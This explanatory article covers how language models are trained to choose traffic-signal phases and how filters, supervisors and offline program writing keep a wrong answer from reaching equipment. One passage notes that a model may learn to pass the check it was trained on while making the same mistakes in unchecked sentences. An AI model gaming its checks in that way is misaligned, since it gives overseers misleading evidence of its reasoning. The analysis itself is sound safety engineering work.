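Lai and colleagues trained LightGPT in two stages. They first let GPT-4 control simulated traffic and saved its prompts, reasoning and choices. They also trained a conventional neural network, the critic, to estimate how much future reward each signal phase would bring, for instance through shorter queues. They kept only the GPT-4 answers that chose the phase with the critic's highest estimate, and fine-tuned smaller models to reproduce those answers word for word.

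In the next stage, the smaller model writes four answers to each prompt, and the critic scores the phase in each. Training then raises the probability of the answers with better phases relative to the others. For one better answer $i$ and one worse answer $j$, the quantity that training minimises comes down to

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-d} + e^{\,d-2\beta}\right), \qquad d = p_i - p_j$$

where $p$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of an answer, and $\beta$ is a fixed margin. The first exponential shrinks as the better answer pulls ahead. The second grows if it pulls too far ahead, so the total is lowest when $d = \beta$. Without this limit, the model could keep pushing down the probability of worse answers, most of which are still perfectly good English, and damage its ability to write.

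The table shows average travel times in seconds on the first Hangzhou data set after each stage. GPT-4 took 319 seconds.

| Training | Llama3-8B | Llama2-13B | Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,136 | 723 | 1,125 |
| Copying all GPT-4 answers | 317 | 313 | 789 |
| Copying only the selected answers | 315 | 312 | 331 |
| Copying, then ranking | 312 | 311 | 328 |

For Llama3-8B, copying accounted for more than 99% of the improvement, and the ranking stage saved another 3 seconds. Selecting the answers made a large difference only for the smallest model. The whole procedure cost about $153, including $136 to collect GPT-4's answers.

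Copying examples can teach the model several things at once, including to use the required format, to prioritise long queues and to name a phase that exists. In HeraldLight's tests, untrained Llama-3.1-8B could not complete the task at all, even with queue forecasts in the prompt, but it could after learning from examples. A drop from 1,136 to 315 seconds therefore shows that the controller works much better, but not how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

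In at least one case, the reasoning improved after training. At the junction where untrained Llama-2-13B wrongly chose NTST, the trained version listed the counts correctly, named the seven queued left-turning cars as the main cause of congestion, and chose NLSL.

Neither stage checks the reasoning, though. The critic scores only the phase, so a GPT-4 answer with a false statement and the right phase passes the selection, and the smaller model learns to copy the false statement. In the ranking stage, if all four answers choose the same phase, they tie even when one gets a queue wrong, and the model learns nothing from that error. This may be how errors such as the false comparison between NLSL and the other phases survived training.

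### Training from results alone

To train Traffic-R1, a model with 3 billion parameters, Zou and colleagues built 3,000 examples, each with a description of the traffic and a recommended phase. DeepSeek-R1 proposed the phases, a simulator tested their effect on vehicle speeds, and two traffic experts reviewed each one. When a proposal failed, the experts chose the phase themselves. The researchers left out explanations so that the model would develop its own reasoning instead of copying it.

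During training, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. An answer gets one reward for matching the recommended phase and another for using the right format, and its score is its total reward minus the group's average. Suppose a match is worth 1, and three out of eight answers match while all eight use the right format. The format reward cancels out, so the matching answers score 1 − 3/8 = 0.625 and the others score −0.375. The score applies to every word of an answer, so a false sentence in a matching answer becomes more likely.

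In a further stage, the model controls a simulated network of 16 junctions. The reward depends on queues and waiting times over a whole series of decisions and is split equally among them. A good decision in a bad run therefore gets the same reward as the bad decisions around it. Zou and colleagues chose this method because a full run produces too much text to train on as one piece.

Traffic-R1 did best in its developers' tests with ordinary traffic. Average travel time was 270 seconds on the first Jinan data set and 278 on the first Hangzhou one, compared with 274 and 299 for a version of LLMLight that learned by copying. When Zhao and colleagues tested the published Traffic-R1 model, its travel time was about 2 seconds longer than LLMLight's on Jinan 1 and 2 seconds shorter on Hangzhou 1. The advantage over copying is therefore not well established for ordinary traffic.

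When given written incident reports, Traffic-R1 chose the same action as traffic managers in 85% of cases, compared with 42% for the fine-tuned LLMLight model. Zou and colleagues conclude that copying leads a model to memorise its examples, while learning from results leads it to reason. The scores fit that explanation, but the test compares only the actions, not the reasoning. Large models with no traffic training matched the managers more often, with 88% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 93% for DeepSeek-R1. Traffic-R1 offers a similar ability in a model small enough to run on cheap hardware.

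### Training on the steps

Zhao and colleagues compared training on outcomes with training on reasoning steps. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 500 of the teacher's answers, then trained it with different versions of reinforcement learning on 3,000 prompts. The outcome reward depends on whether the model picks the best phase and completes all the required steps.

| Training | Jinan 1 (s) | Hangzhou 1 (s) |
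|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 321.2 | 352.1 |
| Warm-up and outcome reward | 305.7 | 334.3 |
| Warm-up and step reward | 293.6 | 321.5 |
| Full method | 289.3 | 315.0 |

The full method adds two ways of dividing credit among the steps. It gives more of the credit for the outcome to steps whose removal changes the model's choice in the deletion test. It also groups answers that make the same claims at the same point and compares the groups' success rates. Suppose that five of eight answers begin by claiming that NLSL has the longest queue, and four of those five choose the best phase. The other three begin with ETWT, and none of them chooses the best phase. The success rates are 80% and 0%, so the method gives the first opening a positive score and the second a negative one. This is fairer than judging each answer as a whole, because it shows where good and bad answers start to differ.

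Step rewards made trips about 12 seconds shorter than outcome rewards did on Jinan 1 and 13 seconds shorter on Hangzhou 1. The full method cut a further 4.3 seconds on Jinan 1, but this gain is less certain because the method's travel time there had a standard deviation of 4.5 seconds over five simulation runs with different random seeds. On Hangzhou 1, the further gain was 6.5 seconds and the standard deviation was 1.4 seconds. All five runs tested the same trained model, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

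It is also unclear which part of the step reward helped. A step scores well if its claims are true and match the teacher's list, which adds information the outcome reward lacks about what matters in each situation. The model may have improved because it stopped making false claims, or because it learned to consider the same factors as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Training once with only the truth test and once with only the matching would separate these explanations.

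Much of ProcessLight's performance also comes from its data. Without information on neighbouring junctions, its time on Jinan 1 rose from 289 to 301 seconds, almost as much as step rewards had reduced it. This version was slower than LLMLight on two of the five data sets and faster on the other three.

Untrained DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the same prompt averaged 291.3 seconds on Jinan 1 over five runs, and the trained model averaged 290.6. On Hangzhou 1, the trained model was ahead by 13 seconds. Training thus brought a 3-billion-parameter model to the level of its much larger teacher or somewhat beyond, and the small model is far cheaper to run.

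### Better reasoning or better choices?

Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can improve the reasoning itself. They counted false claims during training with their step-based method and with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods for language models. With the step-based method, the number of false claims fell quickly and stayed below that of the other two. The reward for the final choice was only slightly higher than with GRPO. Over the last ten training steps, it averaged 0.585 with the step-based method, 0.574 with GRPO and 0.522 with PPO.

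Increasing the weight of the step scores helped only up to a point. When Zhao and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 0.4, travel time rose from 289 to 297 seconds on Jinan 1 and from 315 to 321 seconds on Hangzhou 1. They suggest that too much weight on the steps weakens the signal from the final choice. Making true statements and making good choices are related goals, but a model can get better at one at the expense of the other.

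OracleTSC is a less encouraging example. Before training, its model wrote long, hesitant answers, repeated its analysis and used phase names that don't exist. After training, it wrote two tidy steps and chose ETEL, which gives green to the through and left-turn lanes on the eastern side. It justified this choice by writing that no cars were queuing there and at most four were approaching in the farthest segment. The answer is easier to read, but it mentions no other phase, so a reader can't tell whether other lanes had queues, which would make the argument bad. Jacob and colleagues present the answer as structured and grounded in the data, but caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its choice.

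Sound reasoning about queues should work at any junction, so testing a trained model at a different junction also helps show what it learned. Training the OracleTSC model at a junction in Cologne cut travel time at the Hangzhou junction from 595 to 518 seconds, about a sixth of the reduction achieved by training in Hangzhou itself, which cut it to 147. Training in Hangzhou cut travel time in Cologne from 74 to 61 seconds, about 60% of the reduction achieved by training in Cologne, which cut it to 53. The model seems to have learned some general skill, but also a good deal that suited only the junction where it trained.

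A direct test of whether training repairs the reasoning would sort decisions on unfamiliar traffic, before and after training, by whether the claims were true and whether the model chose the best phase. If the reasoning has improved, false claims should become rarer even among decisions where the model already chose the best phase. None of these studies includes such a breakdown. The test would also need some claims that the training did not reward, because a model may learn to pass the check it was trained on while making the same mistakes in sentences that the program does not check.

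## What keeps a wrong decision from reaching the equipment?

Checking the reasoning does not catch every error, so engineers also limit what a wrong answer can do. The table compares five designs that give a language model fewer decisions to make than LLMLight does.

| Design | What the model decides | What ordinary code or another controller decides |
|---|---|---|
| Action filter | which signal change to recommend | whether the change is legal |
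| Supervisor | settings of a conventional controller | every phase |
| Rare events only | the phase during an emergency | every other phase |
| Offline programmer | the text of a control program | every phase, by running that program |
| Robot planner | which object to move, and where in relation to others | positions, grips and movements |

At the example junction, ChatGPT-3.5 mistakenly gave the green light to the phase with the fewest cars. That decision is a useful test case for the traffic designs.

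### A filter on actions

*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction*, from April 2026, describes a software filter that checks each action against fixed limits before the lights change. A conventional neural network proposes the action, and the language model may change it before the check. A green must last between 10 and 45 seconds, yellow must last 3 seconds, and the phase must suit any waiting pedestrians or emergency vehicles. If the action breaks a limit, the filter either replaces it with the nearest legal one, so that a 60-second green would become 45 seconds, or returns to the neural network's proposal.

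The paper gives placeholder figures for how often the system called the language model (19% to 47% of cases), how many of its explanations were valid (90% to 94%), and how many violations remained after filtering (none). The results section describes these numbers as illustrative and states that real simulation outputs should replace them. The rates of valid explanations quoted earlier for this system are therefore not evidence of how well language models reason about live traffic.

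Even a true count of zero violations would not be very informative, because the filter enforces the same limits that the study uses to count violations. Any remaining violation would be due to a bug in the filter.

A filter of this kind rejects phases that don't exist and greens too short for people to cross. It does not catch ChatGPT-3.5's mistake of choosing ELWL for 30 seconds, because the phase and the duration are both legal, even though none of the 14 queued cars can move during that phase.

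Stricter limits can reduce the damage. In the toy junction with equal traffic, if a controller always serves the shortest queue, the number of waiting cars grows by nine per slot. If a rule forbids the same phase twice in a row, that controller alternates between two phases, and the queues for the other two still grow by three cars each per slot. The total then grows by about 620 cars an hour instead of 925.

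A rule that gives every phase a green at least once in five slots would prevent the jam, because one green clears 15 cars and 15 arrive in five slots. But the model could then choose freely in only one slot out of five. With uneven traffic, the busy phase needs two slots out of five, so the rule would have to change with demand, and the filter would then be doing much of what a conventional controller does.

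Some filters use an action's predicted effect on the system to decide whether to change it. Du and Chan describe control barrier functions, which define a safe set of states and change a command as little as possible to keep the system inside it. Suppose the heated box must stay at or below 30 °C and is now at 29.9 °C with the fan off. A minute of full heating adds about 0.26 °C, so the filter would cut a heater level of 0.82 to about 0.38. If the model left the heater off in a cold box, the filter would correct this only if the safe set also had a minimum temperature.

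### A model that adjusts a conventional controller

The system in *Virtual Traffic Police* never asks the language model for a phase. When an incident occurs, it works as follows:

1. The system receives the time, place and type of the incident. The researchers assume that cameras or drivers supply this description.
2. A program searches a database of past incidents. Each record links an incident to its effect on traffic, and that effect to a controller setting. The search first finds similar incidents, then adds records with a similar effect but a different cause.
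3. The language model reads the description and the records, works out which lanes the incident affects, and writes a weight for each lane.
4. A conventional controller uses the weights to choose every phase until the next update.
5. A language model then judges the reasoning, the size of the adjustment and the choice of lanes. The system stores its verdict with the incident as a new record.

With MaxPressure as the conventional controller, the chosen phase is

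$$p^\star = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{(i,j)\in \mathcal{M}_p} c_{ij}\,w_{ij}$$

where $\mathcal{M}_p$ is the set of movements that phase $p$ releases, $w_{ij}$ is the pressure of the movement from lane $i$ to lane $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the weight that the language model can change.

Suppose an accident closes the northern left-turn lane at the example junction, where four cars are waiting, and the roads beyond are clear. The next table shows how that lane's weight affects the choice.

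| Weight of closed lane | NLSL total | ETWT total | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 5 | NLSL |
| 0.7 | 2.8 + 3 = 5.8 | 5 | NLSL |
| 0.5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 | tie |
| 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 5 | ETWT |

In the study's printed example, the model gave a closed lane a weight of 0.7, then 0.5, then 0 as it received more help. Any weight above zero only postpones the problem, because the closed lane's queue keeps growing. At a weight of 0.5, ten trapped cars count as five. The growing queue also helps explain why MaxPressure performs poorly during accidents when nobody adjusts it.

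The next table gives the average delay per vehicle in the simulations, in seconds. The "model only" column is for step-by-step prompting without past records, and the "full system" columns include them.

| Controller and traffic | Accident, no model | Accident, model only | Accident, full system | Maintenance, no model | Maintenance, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure, heavy | 305.5 | 262.8 | 232.3 | 140.2 | 134.7 |
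| MaxPressure, moderate | 213.4 | 191.9 | 177.9 | 28.5 | 25.9 |
| MPC, heavy | 215.9 | 190.2 | 185.3 | 135.9 | 121.6 |
| MPC, moderate | 197.6 | 186.4 | 166.2 | 54.8 | 49.5 |

The full system cut delay by 14% to 24% after the accident and by 4% to 10% during road maintenance. DeepSeek-V3 and ChatGPT-4o gave identical results with the records, so they probably chose the same weights. A line of code that sets a closed lane's weight to zero might have worked as well, but the study did not include that comparison. The language model would still be useful for turning differently worded incident reports into a list of closed lanes.

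Ambulances were a harder case because the database had no record of them. In heavy traffic under MaxPressure, they lost 97.6 seconds on average without a language model. The full system cut this delay to 5.2 seconds with DeepSeek-V3 and 71.0 with ChatGPT-4o in the first test, then to 0 and 6.3 in the second. Because the second test repeated the same incident, it shows that the system can reuse a lesson but doesn't show that it can handle a new situation.

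The published algorithm stores the verdict from step 5 in the database but does not use it to hold back the new weights, so it cannot stop a bad setting the first time. A figure caption, however, suggests that the controller receives only verified outputs. The researchers leave a safety filter to future work. Without one, a bad setting can give worse results than using no language model. With MPC in heavy traffic, DeepSeek-V3 with the short prompt without reasoning instructions raised ambulance delay from 50.4 to 65.7 seconds.

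This design would prevent ChatGPT-3.5's mistake, because the conventional controller compares the queues. It also keeps the phases and timings within the controller's usual rules. But the model can still adjust the wrong lane's weight, or change a weight in the wrong direction or by too little. A bad weight affects every green until the next update, so the error can last longer than under LLMLight, where a bad choice affects one green. The model also can't request anything that the weights can't express, such as holding all the lights at red.

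### When does a stability guarantee survive?

A stability guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system will stay within certain bounds, or return to them after a disturbance, if the proof's assumptions hold. At a junction, it might show that queues cannot grow without limit if demand is below capacity.

Du and Chan use a form called input-to-state stability:

$$\|x(t)\| \le \beta\big(\|x(0)\|,\,t\big) + \gamma\Big(\sup_{\tau\le t}\|d(\tau)\|\Big)$$

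Here $\|x(t)\|$ is the system's distance from its target state at time $t$. The first term on the right is the effect of the starting state, which fades with time. The second is the deviation that disturbances can add, which grows with the largest disturbance $d$ so far.

They then treat the language model's mistakes as a disturbance, writing the model's setting as the ideal setting plus an error $\delta$. If the controller responds smoothly, this error changes the control action by at most a constant times $\|\delta\|$. A limited error therefore causes a limited disturbance, and the system stays within a range that depends on the size of the error and the time between updates.

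This argument requires that the conventional loop is already stable in the sense above, that it responds smoothly to its settings, and that the model's error has a known bound, at least with high probability. Du and Chan call the result "a design template, not a theorem", because each system has to meet the conditions in its own way.

MaxPressure fails the smoothness condition. In the accident example, raising the weight of the closed lane from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the green from ETWT to NLSL. A simpler argument still works for the toy junction with equal traffic. If the model wrongly lowers the weight of one open phase to 0.1, that phase gets a green only when its queue is about ten times as long as the longest of the others, so its queue settles at roughly 80 to 95 cars. If the weight is zero, the phase never gets a green, and its queue grows by about 310 cars an hour.

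Code that keeps the weight of every open lane at 0.1 or more would therefore keep this junction stable whatever the model writes. Stability only means that the queue stops growing, so drivers could still face a queue of 90 cars. The minimum would also be a problem when a lane really is closed, because the signal would gradually give green time to the cars trapped there. A safer design would allow a weight of zero only when a second source confirms the closure, such as a detector that records no cars leaving.

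Du and Chan rank designs by how strong a guarantee each allows. The strongest guarantees are possible when the model works offline and engineers verify the result before use. Designs in which the model adjusts a proven controller rank second, and designs in which it chooses actions directly rank last. They found almost no stability proofs for systems that include a language model. The main obstacle is bounding the model's error, because a model can be confident when it is wrong, so engineers can't tell from its output how large the error is.

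### A model that acts only in unusual events

A controller can also leave ordinary traffic to a conventional method and let language models choose the signal phase only in emergencies. In *VLMLight*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this design on simulated copies of real junctions. A model that accepts images describes the view from each approach, and a language model reads the descriptions and decides whether the situation is routine. If it is, a controller trained by reinforcement learning picks the phase. If it isn't, for example because there is an ambulance, three language-model agents take over. The first sorts the descriptions by phase, the second chooses a phase, and the third checks that the choice is legal.

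The table gives results in seconds for two of the junctions. For each junction, "Trained controller" is the reinforcement learning method with the shortest travel time there.

| Controller | Songdo, travel time, all vehicles | Songdo, waiting time, emergency vehicles | Yau Ma Tei, travel time, all vehicles | Yau Ma Tei, waiting time, emergency vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure | 93.7 | 35.4 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
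| Trained controller | 86.8 | 22.0 | 38.1 | 5.2 |
| Model without the split | 105.5 | 11.1 | 62.5 | 5.9 |
| VLMLight | 87.1 | 7.5 | 39.8 | 2.2 |

VLMLight cut emergency vehicles' waiting time by 66% in Songdo, South Korea, and by 58% in Yau Ma Tei, Hong Kong, compared with the trained controller. Wang and colleagues report that overall travel time rose by less than 1%, which is correct for Songdo, but in Yau Ma Tei it rose by 4.5%. Without the split, the model helped emergency vehicles in Songdo but slowed overall traffic at both junctions, which supports keeping it away from routine decisions.

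The conventional methods in this comparison apparently had no rule that prioritises emergency vehicles. A program that gives a green light to any approach with a detected ambulance would be a stronger baseline.

In routine traffic, the language model can't do harm by mistaking a shorter queue for a longer one, because it does not compare queues. But if the image model misses an ambulance, the trained controller continues as if there were none. If the image model reports an ambulance that isn't there, the slower agents take over unnecessarily. And if the agents choose the wrong approach road for a real ambulance, the resulting signal phase is still legal, so the third agent has no grounds to reject it.

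Removing the legality check made little difference in Songdo because, according to the researchers, illegal choices were rare. Emergency vehicles waited 8.1 seconds without the check and 7.5 seconds with it. The check is itself a language model, although a line of code could test whether a phase is on the list of legal phases.

The full chain of agents took 11.5 seconds to answer. Wang and colleagues consider this fast enough because the shortest green light and the yellow that follows last 13 seconds in total. But an ambulance travelling at 11 metres per second covers about 125 metres in the time the chain takes to answer. The model also does nothing to improve ordinary traffic, and it responds to a new kind of event only if the first language model classifies the event as unusual.

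### A model that writes the control program

*EvoSignal* (October 2026) uses language models to develop a traffic-light controller but not to run it. Two DeepSeek-V4 models revise a set of 11 starting programs based on ideas such as MaxPressure and fair waiting times. Each program has one part that extracts traffic features, one that scores the signal phases, and an optional one that adjusts the scores for conditions elsewhere in the network. A simulator runs each new version for an hour of traffic and reports where queues built up. After 200 rounds, the researchers keep the program with the best score.

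The score combines travel time, queue length and waiting time. The default version weights them at 40%, 30% and 30%. A second version weights travel time and queue length at 48% each and waiting time at 4%. Waiting time means how long the cars now stopped have been standing, not their total wait over a trip. The table gives both measures in seconds.

| Controller | Jinan 1, travel | Jinan 1, waiting | Hangzhou 2, travel | Hangzhou 2, waiting |
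|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure | 281.6 | 44.5 | 347.7 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4 choosing each phase | 275.3 | 46.6 | 335.8 | 66.0 |
| EvoSignal, default | 277.7 | 34.3 | 327.8 | 31.3 |
| EvoSignal, travel and queues | 271.9 | 42.0 | 329.8 | 61.5 |

The researchers developed both programs on Jinan 1 and ran them unchanged in Hangzhou. Across five data sets, waiting time under the default program was 17% to 49% shorter than under the best of 12 competitors. Its results for travel time were less consistent. On Hangzhou 1, travel time was 315 seconds under the default program and 304 under the reinforcement learning controller Advanced-CoLight.

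Small differences in travel time are uncertain because the competitors' results come from earlier publications. *EvoSignal* describes 5 seconds of yellow within each 30-second slot, which the program avoids by keeping the same phase, while LLMLight's description adds those 5 seconds after a 30-second green. Both used the same simulation code, so the timing may differ only in the descriptions. This difference probably can't explain a halving of the waiting time in Hangzhou.

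A program with ChatGPT-3.5's inverted rule would jam the network in its first simulated hour and get a poor score. Testing also exposes programs that crash. The finished code never gives an unreadable answer or waits for a language model to respond, but it can still contain an error that appears only in conditions the simulator never produced. In further tests with heavier traffic and with a full day of traffic, the programs lost their advantage in some cases. The researchers also warn that a change to the code may not match the model's explanation of it, but engineers can read and test the code itself.

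The drawback is that the finished program responds only to inputs it was written for. If it has no input for ambulances, it can't give them priority, and adding a sentence to a prompt won't change that.

### A robot planner that cannot give coordinates

A robot has far more possible actions than a traffic light, so engineers can't list the legal ones. *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning* (Tankersley, Amiri Golilarz and Korivand, 2026) instead limits the kind of information the model may supply. GPT-5 mini reads a summary of the objects on a table and names the object to move, its target, the preferred direction of approach and any objects to avoid. A program rejects plans that contain coordinates, joint angles or gripper widths.

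Fixed modules calculate everything else. If the model names an object to avoid, code measures it with a depth camera, adds a margin for the gripper and plans a path around it. If a grip or placement fails, the model receives a description of the failure and can suggest another plan, which must pass the same checks.

The simulated arm completed 37 of 40 tasks, compared with 4 of 40 for a baseline. The baseline placed the same restrictions on the language model and lacked only a second model, Qwen3-VL 8B, which helped identify objects in images. The gap therefore does not measure the benefit of the restrictions. A fair test of them would include a condition in which the language model supplies coordinates.

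The design blocks invented positions, and its planning software checks each movement for collisions. But it does not stop a robot from carrying the wrong object along a valid path, so a robot could still bring a toddler a knife, as one did in an earlier test. An obstacle that the model fails to name also gets no extra margin. Tankersley and colleagues acknowledge that their robot may be less flexible than one whose model controls movement directly. The robot can perform only tasks that its fixed routines support.

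### What runs on real equipment?

All five of these designs come from simulations. Evidence from real equipment is more limited and mostly concerns other designs, as the next table shows.

| Setting | What the language model did | What stood between it and the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Ten junctions in a Chinese city (Traffic-R1) | drafted the next day's signal plan | officials, who reviewed and revised the plan |
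| An occupied office | adjusted temperature settings | people, who took part in the decisions |
| A greenhouse with a live plant (GPT-4o) | set the heater and fan | no human approval of each action |
| A two-armed robot (GPT-6 Astra) | controlled the arms from images | no human approval of each action |

Traffic-R1 is a trained model. It is unclear whether a language model makes the decisions in the AI systems at junctions in Shanghai and Beijing.

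The August 2026 review *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* concludes that the evidence supports using these models to interpret incidents, suggest strategies and configure controllers within limits. It does not find that they control traffic better than specialised methods.

Some systems have not yet been used on real equipment. Lai and colleagues plan to feed LLMLight data from existing cameras and sensors in the road. They expect difficulty connecting it to current equipment and adapting it to local traffic rules. LLMLight may also surprise drivers, who are used to lights that change in a fixed order and could not predict which phase it would choose next. Tankersley and colleagues plan to move their system to a physical arm, where sensor noise, calibration errors and delays will test the fixed modules as well as the language model.
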